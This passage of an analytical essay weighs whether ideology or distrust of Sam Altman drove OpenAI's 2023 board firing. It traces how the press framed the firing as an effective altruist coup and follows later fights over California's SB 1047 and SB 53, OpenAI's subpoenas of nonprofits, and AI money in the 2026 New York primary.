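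The paper is good evidence that Toner was willing to criticise OpenAI in public over safety. It contributed to the firing indirectly, through Altman's response. TechCrunch reports that Altman misled another director about McCauley's position on removing Toner, the fifth incident on McCauley's list. The dispute also gave the directors a reason to act quickly, because if Altman had replaced Toner with an ally, only three of the six directors would have been ready to vote against him.

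It does not suggest that the four were working together all along. Sutskever supported Toner's removal only weeks before he joined her in firing Altman.

### The weekend after the firing

Other evidence for an ideological motive comes from the days after the decision. In one meeting, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent, and said she had put it even more bluntly than that. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong then.

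Toner's remark follows from OpenAI's unusual legal structure, though it sounds fanatical to an investor or an employee. The directors owed their loyalty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not to the company's survival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had even promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project came close to building such an AI first. Toner may well have been wrong that the mission could survive OpenAI's collapse. Her remark shows that she put the mission above the company, but it doesn't explain why she had voted to fire Altman.

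The talks with Anthropic are the other evidence. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made contact first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner.

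Toner denies this. In a social media post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the talks took place, so the dispute is about who arranged the call and who favored a merger.

The talks with Anthropic make the theory of a movement acting together more plausible. The directors were considering giving OpenAI to a company led by people who had left OpenAI partly over safety, one of whom was married to Open Philanthropy's former head. But the timing is evidence against a plan, because the directors had already appointed Murati when they fired Altman, and they spoke to Anthropic only after the decision, while they were struggling to hold the company together. Sutskever had heard only speculation that Anthropic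 approached a director that month.

### Did the movement act together?

OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to look for coordination, and they asked Sutskever about jobs, marriages and family ties that linked Toner to Anthropic. But nobody has published a message in which Open Philanthropy or anyone else in the movement asked a director to remove Altman.

The search for a new director is better evidence of an attempt to gain control. Heath reports that OpenAI considered four AI safety experts for the board before the firing: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. At least three had links to Open Philanthropy. Cotra worked there, Christiano had advised it, and it funded Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead. If one of the three had joined, people close to effective altruism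 would have had three of the seven votes.

However, Open Philanthropy funded so much of the AI safety field that the board would have had trouble finding a prominent expert with no connection to the funder. The directors also discussed the candidates with Altman, who knew what they wanted and was able to prevent it for months.

The firing was badly prepared. WilmerHale found that the directors had rushed it without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They did not expect it to destabilise the company. Sutskever blamed the board's inexperience, and said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board made Murati chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision, and replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. People who had long planned to take over OpenAI would probably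 have had a willing successor ready, although they could have planned the takeover incompetently.

Distrust of Altman explains the most evidence, including Murati's and Sutskever's complaints, D'Angelo's vote, and what Toner and McCauley said under oath. Effective altruism probably played a smaller part. It may have influenced how seriously Toner and McCauley took their duty to supervise a dangerous technology, and the board could not have fired Altman without both their votes.

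The directors could not keep Altman out. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Many employees also had money at stake, since the firing coincided with an offer to buy their shares. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying of OpenAI that his company was "below them, above them, around them".

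When Altman returned, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and in March 2024 he was on the board that unanimously endorsed Altman as OpenAI's leader.

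## How was the firing turned into a story about an ideological coup?

OpenAI's board fired Altman fifteen days after a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. Earlier that autumn, Politico had reported on effective altruist money in Washington, and President Biden had issued his order on AI.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October | Bankman-Fried's trial opens in New York |
| 13 October | Politico publishes its first article on the Horizon fellows |
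| 30 October | Biden signs his executive order on AI |
| 2 November | The jury convicts Bankman-Fried on all seven counts |
| 17 November | OpenAI's board fires Altman |
| 20 November | The first articles blaming or discussing effective altruism appear |
| 21 November | OpenAI announces a deal for Altman's return |

These events had separate causes. But someone who had never heard of effective altruism in September could have heard in October that it was the philosophy of a fraudster and of a network of congressional advisers, and by late November that it had nearly destroyed the company behind ChatGPT.

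### The missing reason

The directors' statement gave one reason, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and on legal advice they said almost nothing else in public. Other explanations came out over the weekend. Sutskever told staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission, which some employees took to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". On Sunday night the four directors told staff in a memo that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Emmett Shear, the new interim chief executive, then wrote that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety".

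Three of the four explanations suggested that the firing was not about safety, and none included an example of anything Altman had done. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published on the Monday, concluded that the explanations together all but exonerated him and that the board's silence had made him the hero of the story.

The silence also kept reporters from learning what Altman had told the board, though they could look up where Toner and McCauley had worked. The directors' careers were therefore the best evidence anyone outside the company had, and those careers had ties to effective altruism.

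The word "coup" came from OpenAI's staff. At the meeting with Sutskever, employees asked whether the firing was a coup or a hostile takeover. He said he understood why they had chosen the word but disagreed with it. They could use it without any theory about ideology, because four directors had removed a popular chief executive without warning.

The ideological explanation for the firing came from Altman's allies. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into colleagues' doubts about Altman. Farrow and Marantz also describe how his advisers built a public case for his return. One adviser, the crisis-communications manager Chris Lehane, has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated a coup. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor who sat on Microsoft's board, had called around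 for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and found none. He told Satya Nadella privately that the cause of the firing might be "effective-altruism craziness".

These two men had no more access to the board's reasons than the reporters did, though their stake in the story doesn't mean they were wrong about it.

### Monday's articles

Fortune published *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) at 9.46 on Monday morning, New York time. Roberts begins by noting that a start-up founded by "a guy named Sam" had imploded the previous November and that it had now happened again. He calls this a funny coincidence, but names effective altruism as a "notable overlap" between the two companies. The article ran in Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter, whose readers had just followed the FTX trial.

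Roberts's evidence included the ties of two directors, Toner and McCauley, to effective altruism. He was unsure whether Sutskever belonged to the movement, and relied on stories from The Atlantic in which Sutskever led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI" and burned a wooden effigy of a badly behaved AI. Roberts admitted it was hard to know how much effective altruism had contributed to the firing.

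The comparison between Sam Bankman-Fried and Sam Altman fails because their roles were different. Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist who deceived people at FTX. Two people with ties to the movement helped to dismiss Altman from OpenAI because they thought he was deceiving them.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* at about the same time, and the article also ran in Forbes. It says the real story "may be" the board's concern about AI safety, which it traces to effective altruism's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley, but the headline leaves out the "may". The article also calls the movement's leaders prone to ethical lapses, a charge that fits FTX much better than anything the directors had done.

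Platformer used much of the same material and reached a different conclusion. It too mentioned the two directors' ties and Bankman-Fried's fraud, but it explained that effective altruists had funded research on AI risk long before chatbots were popular, and said they had been right to worry. It also suggested a reason for the firing unrelated to the movement: Altman was promoting a cryptocurrency project, raising a venture fund and seeking billions for a chip company while running a nonprofit that was supposed to be cautious. Platformer still said the board had "overplayed its hand" and that AI safety advocates now looked like laughingstocks.

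### The wrong religion

The same day, Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, published an opinion piece in The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication, and mocked Toner's job title at Georgetown. Three weeks later, Fortune (2023) quoted him making the same charge against "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion". But two of the four directors who voted against Altman had no known ties to effective altruism. Khosla also stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI fell apart, since his firm had invested in it, as The Information disclosed in a note.

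Hoffman was more careful in public than Khosla. On the day of Khosla's second remark, Hoffman called the firing "a failure of board governance", a criticism that doesn't depend on what anyone believed.

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, a crypto exchange that had competed with FTX, wrote the most quotable version of the coup theory. "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", he wrote, the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is accelerationists' word for people who want AI to slow down.) Armstrong offered no evidence, and his sentence was conditional. Roberts kept the "if" when quoting him, but readers can easily forget it.

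The most ambitious version came from Infonomena, a newsletter sympathetic to the accelerationists. Its *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* groups "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and effective altruists together. It acknowledges that the groups overlap only partly and that not every director belonged to one, but says they share relationships and philosophical foundations. It lists "Covid, FTX, and now OpenAI" as the work of a political movement that wants government control and "disguised quasi-private control" of important technologies. Its list of the movement's demands includes both White House limits on computing and the "non-profit board coup". Its evidence for this common movement is mostly that the supposed members all worry about disasters. It also states as fact the disputed claim that researchers trying to prevent a pandemic caused Covid.

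Within three days of the firing, one writer had linked FTX, the president's order and OpenAI in a single sentence as parts of one plot. All three stories were in the news at the time, but nothing new had come out about the board.

### The fullest version

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), written before Altman's return, made the most detailed case that the firing was an ideological coup. It concluded that the firing "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology" and that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI".

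Some of the evidence in the Daily Beast article is good. McCauley had sat on the board of a leading effective altruist charity with William MacAskill. She and Toner were on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and spoken at effective altruism conferences. The week before the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesman had told VentureBeat that none of the board's members were effective altruists. The Daily Beast reasonably treated that as misleading, but nobody has shown that Toner or McCauley asked the company to deny it.

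Other parts of the case are much weaker. The article says that all the remaining directors had links to the movement, but it never mentions Adam D'Angelo, whose vote the others needed. It says Toner "likely directed" a large part of Open Philanthropy's AI funding, whereas her Georgetown biography says she was a senior research analyst who advised grantmakers. It also mentions Georgetown University's financial links with China, which have no bearing on why she voted to fire Altman.

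The Daily Beast article's most serious fault is that it quotes Lightcap's message selectively. It reports his statement that the removal was not a response to malfeasance, and infers that the board's stated reason was a pretext. But it leaves out that he also ruled out safety as a reason in the same sentence, which contradicts the article's theory.

Shear's appointment is better evidence. He had said that AI development should slow from a speed of ten to one or two, and had once written that he would rather see Nazis rule the world than risk the end of everything of value on a coin toss. The directors who chose him as chief executive presumably didn't mind caution. But he joined after the vote, so his opinions cannot explain it, and he said he would not have taken the job without "board support for commercializing our awesome models".

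### The Wall Street Journal and after

On 22 November, as Altman was returning to OpenAI, the Wall Street Journal published *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—And Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, by McMillan and Seetharaman. Its subheading presents Altman's removal as a sign of the power of effective altruists, who in its account want slower progress in AI, and his return as a sign that this power had limits. The article gave the theory the authority of a large newspaper's reporters, whereas earlier versions had come mostly from columnists and investors.

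Infonomena added quotations from the Journal's coverage to its own article as confirmation. According to one, Altman believed that people who worried too much about safety and were influenced by effective altruism now controlled the board. Another described fears inside the company about Toner because of her old job at Open Philanthropy and her paper praising Anthropic. These reports are good evidence of what Altman and his colleagues believed, but the board had fired Altman, so his view of its motives needed checking against the directors' own accounts.

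Other publications described two camps. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* set "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, against "boomers", who play down the danger and stress the benefits. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* reported that many observers saw a "quasi-religious schism". The disagreement in the industry was real, and OpenAI had people on both sides. But putting the directors in one camp and Altman in the other assumes that the disagreement caused the vote.

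By the following Sunday, Orlowski (2023) was telling the story without hedges. In *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published in the British magazine Spiked, he wrote that OpenAI "was founded on the principles of EA", that its board "consists of EA enthusiasts", and that the board could close the company if it strayed from those principles. In fact, the directors' duty was to OpenAI's own mission, which Altman, Brockman and Elon Musk had helped to write, and only two of the six directors had known ties to the movement.

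### Dissenting readings

A few writers thought the argument about ideology distracted from the money. The Gazelle's *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023), in a student newspaper at New York University Abu Dhabi, called "accelerationism vs. altruism" a misguided narrative. It attributed the coup to Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and for a few days looked likely to get nearly all of OpenAI's staff without buying the company or facing an antitrust case. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* similarly treated the crisis as the defeat of a nonprofit board meant to protect the company from the industry's pursuit of growth.

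The dissenters disagreed with Khosla about who had won and who should have won, but they largely agreed with him about what the directors believed. The Gazelle also called many of the directors effective altruists, mentioned Bankman-Fried, and said that debates over safety had probably contributed to the firing. It also criticised accelerationists for mocking AI safety advocates as weak and effeminate. Even writers suspicious of Microsoft accepted the most doubtful part of the coup theory.

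### What effective altruists said

Some effective altruists accepted it too. In an early post about the firing on the movement's online forum, one user noted that two of the four remaining directors were associated with effective altruism, which would matter if safety turned out to be the reason. One commenter wrote that if the board thought Altman was taking the company in an unsafe direction, "I'm glad they did this." Another suggested that even if he started a rival company, the disruption might slow AI by a few months, which could be critically important.

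The commenters there were guessing at the board's reasons, just as Khosla was, and they argued with one another. Their guessing suggests that the movement had not planned the firing, though some of the comments could be taken as evidence that effective altruists would welcome a coup. One commenter called the directors' conduct "grossly unprofessional". Another wrote that it was "another SBF situation", in which effective altruists had gained control of billions of dollars and acted irresponsibly. Someone replied that Sutskever had probably started it. When Shear denied that safety was the reason, one participant said the news had demolished their theory.

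Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had given millions to groups linked to effective altruism, said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He meant that the world should not rely on them. But in calling them "EA-motivated", he also attributed OpenAI's structure to the movement, which made it easier for critics to do the same.

### From Toner to Anthropic, link by link

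Almost two years later, OpenAI's lawyers returned to the directors' connections. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one of them, Sarah Eddy, asks Sutskever six questions that move from Toner to Anthropic.

| Link in Eddy's questions | Sutskever's answer | Was it true in November 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Toner was associated with Open Philanthropy | He had "vague knowledge of that" | Yes, but as a former employee who had left years earlier |
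| Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky | He believed it was, or used to be | Yes. Karnofsky helped to found it and had run it |
| Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei | Yes | Yes |
| Daniela and Dario Amodei are siblings | Yes, once Eddy had corrected her first question, which had them married to each other | Yes |
| Both Amodeis are with Anthropic | Yes | Yes, as its president and chief executive |
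| Karnofsky is also associated with Anthropic | He was unsure, but believed so "at least at some point" | Only through his wife. He joined the staff in early 2025 |

Eddy then asked about Toner's October 2023 paper, and Sutskever recalled that it praised Anthropic. The order of the questions suggests that Toner had acted on Anthropic's behalf, though Eddy never said so. A listener who reaches that conclusion on their own may not notice that nobody has argued for it.

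Most of the links are accurate, but they are of different kinds and from different times: a job that had ended, a marriage, a family tie and a job that had not yet begun. For the chain to explain Toner's vote, a wish of Dario Amodei's would have had to pass to his sister, from her to her husband, from him to the organisation he used to run, and from there to someone who no longer worked for it. If each of those four steps independently had a 70 per cent chance, which is generous, the chance of all four would be only about 24 per cent.

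Toner and Karnofsky had been colleagues, so he could have spoken to her directly. Nobody has produced a message or a witness to show that he did.

The same method would also implicate Altman and D'Angelo. Altman was closer to Anthropic than Toner was. Dario and Daniela Amodei had both worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky had served with Altman on its board. Nobody concludes from this that Altman was secretly working for Anthropic. D'Angelo sat on the board of Dustin Moskovitz's company, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, yet D'Angelo kept his seat on OpenAI's board when Altman returned.

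The chain shows that some of the people who worried about AI at OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy belonged to one small social world. That is a good reason to ask about conflicts of interest, especially as the directors briefly discussed merging with Anthropic on a call after the firing. But Sutskever was on that call and could describe it, so it is direct evidence, and its significance doesn't depend on Karnofsky's marriage.

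However strong the chain was, it would explain only one of the four votes. It doesn't explain the vote of Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone and opposed the merger.

OpenAI had a reason to ask these questions. Musk's side was using the firing as evidence that Altman could not be trusted, and the directors who fired him would be less convincing if they seemed biased. Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time. After the transcript became public, a blogger repeated the chain under the heading "The Helen Toner Problem" but left out the lawyer's objections.

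### Did the press change its account?

The later evidence came out slowly. Toner first spoke publicly in December 2023, and *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) led with her claim that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. She did not give detailed examples of what Altman had kept from the board until May 2024. Fortune, which had paired Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried six months earlier, put one of those examples in its headline, but the article, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), still introduced her as "one of the ringleaders".

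The Wall Street Journal's account changed more. Its November 2023 headline had put a fervent belief at the centre of the story. A March 2025 article by Keach Hagey focused instead on Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time of the firing, and described him as having waited for the board's membership to change so that Altman could be replaced. Lawyers showed Sutskever the article at his deposition.

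When the deposition appeared, Sun (2025), in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, rejected the earlier explanation: "The crisis wasn't ideology. It was governance failure." Other coverage focused more on the merger, and Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* began with Anthropic's excitement about the idea. Both articles reported the testimony accurately, but a reader of Drew's could easily conclude that the coup theory had gained support.

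By the 2026 trial, reporters were mostly asking whether Altman was honest. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reported Mira Murati's sworn statement that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described Musk's lawyers using testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Sutskever and Toner had voted to fire Altman in 2023, as members of the board that Khosla dismissed as zealots that year.

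The press therefore revised the story in new articles rather than by correcting the old ones. Platformer corrected only the amount of money OpenAI had initially raised. Roberts had hedged enough that he had little to correct. The Daily Beast had hedged less, and its article still says the firing had nothing to do with misconduct.

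## How was the charge used in fights over AI bills?

In February 2024, three months after OpenAI's board fired Altman, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Most of the AI industry opposed it, and some opponents called it an effective altruist bill. In 2026 a student newspaper made a similar charge about an open letter and two bills in Congress.

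### SB 1047 and its sponsors

The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Companies building such models would have had to test them for safety, be able to switch them off, and send their safety plans to the state attorney general. The attorney general could have held a company liable if a model it directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

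Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature, replacing a planned regulatory body with a nine-member board and leaving much of the work to an existing state agency (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Google, Meta and OpenAI, which would all have had to comply, said that the bill would hold back innovation and that California should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the way companies develop it. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, such as the spread of biological weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The merits of these arguments don't depend on whether effective altruists were involved with the bill.

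In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that many of the bill's details came from them. It also quotes a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI.

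The Center for AI Safety had the clearest ties to effective altruism, because Open Philanthropy was a major funder. Fortune (2024) reported that someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with links to the movement, including groups that Jaan Tallinn had funded. Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." Fortune lists Y Combinator among the bill's critics.

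### Was it an effective altruist bill?

The policy writer Dean Ball made a much longer case that summer in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted the bill "in all but name" after receiving nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He thought the bill would gradually end advanced open-source AI. Anyone can download and alter an open-source model, so its developer can't control what people do with it, and he expected few companies to release one if they might be liable for the results. He added that many effective altruists would welcome this, because they consider open-source AI a threat to life on Earth.

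Ball also explained how a small movement could have so much influence. When ChatGPT appeared, legislators felt they had to do something about AI but didn't know what. Most of the groups already working on AI policy were effective altruist, and legislators listened to them "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". In Washington, Chuck Schumer then invited more than 150 people with varied opinions to a series of forums. Ball thought Congress came away calmer, and he saw no equivalent in Sacramento.

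As with RAND and Biden's order, the evidence concerns a particular text, and the bill's supporters agree that the sponsors shaped it. But the sponsors put their names on the bill. Ball also quotes Nathan Calvin, the senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety, who said the center set up its lobbying arm after "getting lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener". So Wiener sought out the advocates, at least in part, which is hard to describe as infiltration.

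Ball's explanation of Wiener's own motives is weaker. Wiener has long campaigned for California to build more housing. Open Philanthropy, an early funder of that cause, had given about $5 million to pro-housing groups, including $500,000 to one that sponsored one of his housing bills. Ball concludes that it is "not surprising" that Wiener agrees with effective altruists about AI. But the grants are weak evidence of Wiener's views on AI, because he wanted more housing anyway. Ball also offers the simpler explanation that Wiener thinks Congress never acts on technology, so California has to.

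Ball's claim about a conflict of interest was better supported. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold companies help complying with SB 1047. After Pirate Wires, the magazine that published Ball's article, reported on this, Hendrycks announced that he would divest. This is the closest the article comes to evidence that the people behind the bill stood to profit.

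Ball overstated how isolated the bill's supporters were when he wrote that almost everyone relevant outside effective altruism had opposed it for months. The bill did have formidable opponents, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, supported it, and both houses of the legislature passed it.

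Ball's article mentions neither Bankman-Fried nor OpenAI's board. He could make his argument without them by writing about grants, a sponsor and a draft.

Other opponents made the opposite accusation. One statement in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a collection from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, calls the bill "a play for regulatory capture" by big companies. That seems unlikely, since Google, Meta and OpenAI were all trying to defeat the bill, and its cost threshold exempted nearly all of their smaller rivals.

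Calvin answered the critics by separating the bill from its proposers' beliefs. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that people didn't have to find a "terminator" scenario plausible to support SB 1047. He said that AI could also cause more ordinary disasters, by helping hackers shut down infrastructure or helping someone make a biological weapon, and that many eminent scientists were worried. This is a fair answer to Tan, who had said nothing about what the bill would do. It is a weaker answer to Ball, who had also argued that the liability rules were bad regardless of anyone's beliefs.

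### The reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these reasons:

- By covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.
- It ignored how people used a model. A large model would have faced strict standards even when it did something basic, while the bill took no account of whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.
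- It might hold back innovation that serves the public.
- Regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are changing, and the bill did not.

Newsom does not give effective altruism as a reason or mention the sponsors, their funders or anyone's ideology, and he calls the bill "well-intentioned". He agrees with Wiener on the point the movement cares about most, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts. His first objection suggests that the bill covered too little, whereas Ball thought it covered far too much.

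Governors write veto messages for the public and can leave reasons out, so the message doesn't prove the charge had no effect on Newsom. He came closest to the charge when he demanded evidence. Ball had dismissed the sponsors' theories as "quasi-scientific jargon", and a governor who had heard that the bill came from a movement with strange ideas might well ask for more science. But researchers with no interest in the movement had also asked for more evidence, and the industry's lobbying alone would be enough to explain the veto. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the three sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world and promised to keep working on legislation.

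### SB 53

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Senator Wiener. It requires large AI companies to report on safety but, unlike SB 1047, does not require them to be able to switch their models off. Before Wiener wrote the final version, Newsom had asked for advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

Encode, formerly Encode Justice, lobbied for SB 53, and Calvin had moved there from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 because of who was behind it, he had much the same reason to veto SB 53. The obvious difference between the bills is what they required. SB 53 also had supporters with little connection to effective altruism. A press release from Wiener's office quotes the head of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, praising the bill's "smart guardrails".

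Among the leading AI companies, only Anthropic endorsed the bill, according to Zeff. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The endorsement shows that Anthropic wanted the law. But to show capture in the economists' sense, Sacks would have needed to explain how a duty to publish safety information gives Anthropic an advantage over Google or OpenAI when Anthropic has to obey it too.

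### OpenAI's subpoenas

While California was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, reproduces Calvin's account in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, which had filed a brief in the company's litigation with Elon Musk supporting some of his arguments against its restructuring. OpenAI asked for any documents about Musk's part in founding Encode, and for communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI that February.

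Calvin said this was easy to answer because no such documents existed. He was more worried by the company's demand for everything Encode had on SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI", which The Verge reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Encode had a staff of three, and Calvin thought free legal help had saved it thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands.

At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and six had taken no part in the case, according to Particle News. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, gave an account similar to Calvin's. He said OpenAI wanted all his organisation's communications with journalists, legislators, other advocacy groups and former OpenAI employees. The Decoder quotes Johnston as saying that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied "man I wish". The Midas Project,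 Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied receiving money from Musk. Some groups reported that insurers refused to cover them afterwards.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether critics who had suddenly become active were coordinating with Musk, and who was paying for their campaigns. He said sending a deputy was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on making the bill consistent with other standards. But The Verge reported that the company had publicly fought the bill.

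Like the capture narrative, Kwon's suspicion involved hidden money and coordinated critics, but the suspected funder was a business rival rather than an ideological movement. Asking Encode about Musk was reasonable, because Encode had taken his side on some points in court. It is much harder to see why a search for Musk's money required a small nonprofit's correspondence about a state bill. A subpoena is a better test of secret funding than a chart of who knows whom, because the recipient is legally required to answer. No public document shows that Musk paid any of these groups.

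### The campaign against Alex Bores

New York passed its own AI safety law in 2025, the RAISE Act, which set requirements for companies that build the most advanced models. The governor signed a version of it that December. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the State Assembly and a former computer engineer, helped write the act. He was running for Congress in a Manhattan district.

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation of AI, made Bores its main target. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the network had raised over $100 million by June 2026 and entered nearly 30 races.

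The network spent more than $7 million on advertisements against Bores, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Some of them attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration authorities. Lonsdale was therefore helping to pay for attacks on a candidate for working at Lonsdale's own company. The advertisements targeted Democratic voters in Manhattan, who mostly dislike immigration raids and rarely have an opinion about effective altruism. Bores complained that spending on this scale would frighten other legislators away from regulating AI.

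At first, most of the money was spent against Bores. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported $1.95 million in advertisements attacking him and about $600,000 from a group supporting him. A poll by Public First Action, which funds political committees that favour stronger AI rules, had him narrowly ahead with 20 per cent. Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million. The Verge reported that Bores's campaign had never planned to focus on AI safety, and that the rival committees had made it the main subject.

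By the end, Alex Bores's supporters had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. AInauten's summary of The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) lists $19.26 million spent for Bores and $8.15 million against him. The Verge article called the result a draw between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June. Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35, and nobody else got more than 11, according to City & State (2026). Leading the Future could claim a victory, but it is hard to know how much its advertisements affected the result. Lasher was the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and a committee backed by Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, had spent $10 million supporting him. Including the money spent against Bores, outside groups spent about $18 million to help Lasher and $19 million to help Bores. The industry's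 donors had spent $8 million opposing Bores, but Lasher also supported the RAISE Act, which he had co-sponsored.

### How the two sides' money compares

Bores's race was the only one up to then in which both sides had spent heavily, but they were active in many others.

| | Groups that want stronger AI rules | Groups that want lighter AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Anthropic | Greg Brockman, Joe Lonsdale, Andreessen Horowitz |
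| Largest known sum available | $20 million from Anthropic to Public First Action | Over $100 million raised by Leading the Future |
| Spent on the 2026 elections by late June | Nearly $28 million | $22 million |
| Spent on Bores's race | $19.26 million for him | $8.15 million against him |

The election totals are Transformer's count, as reported by Fortune (2026). NOTUS puts Leading the Future's own spending slightly higher, at about $24 million, and says the network still had a reported $50 million in the bank.

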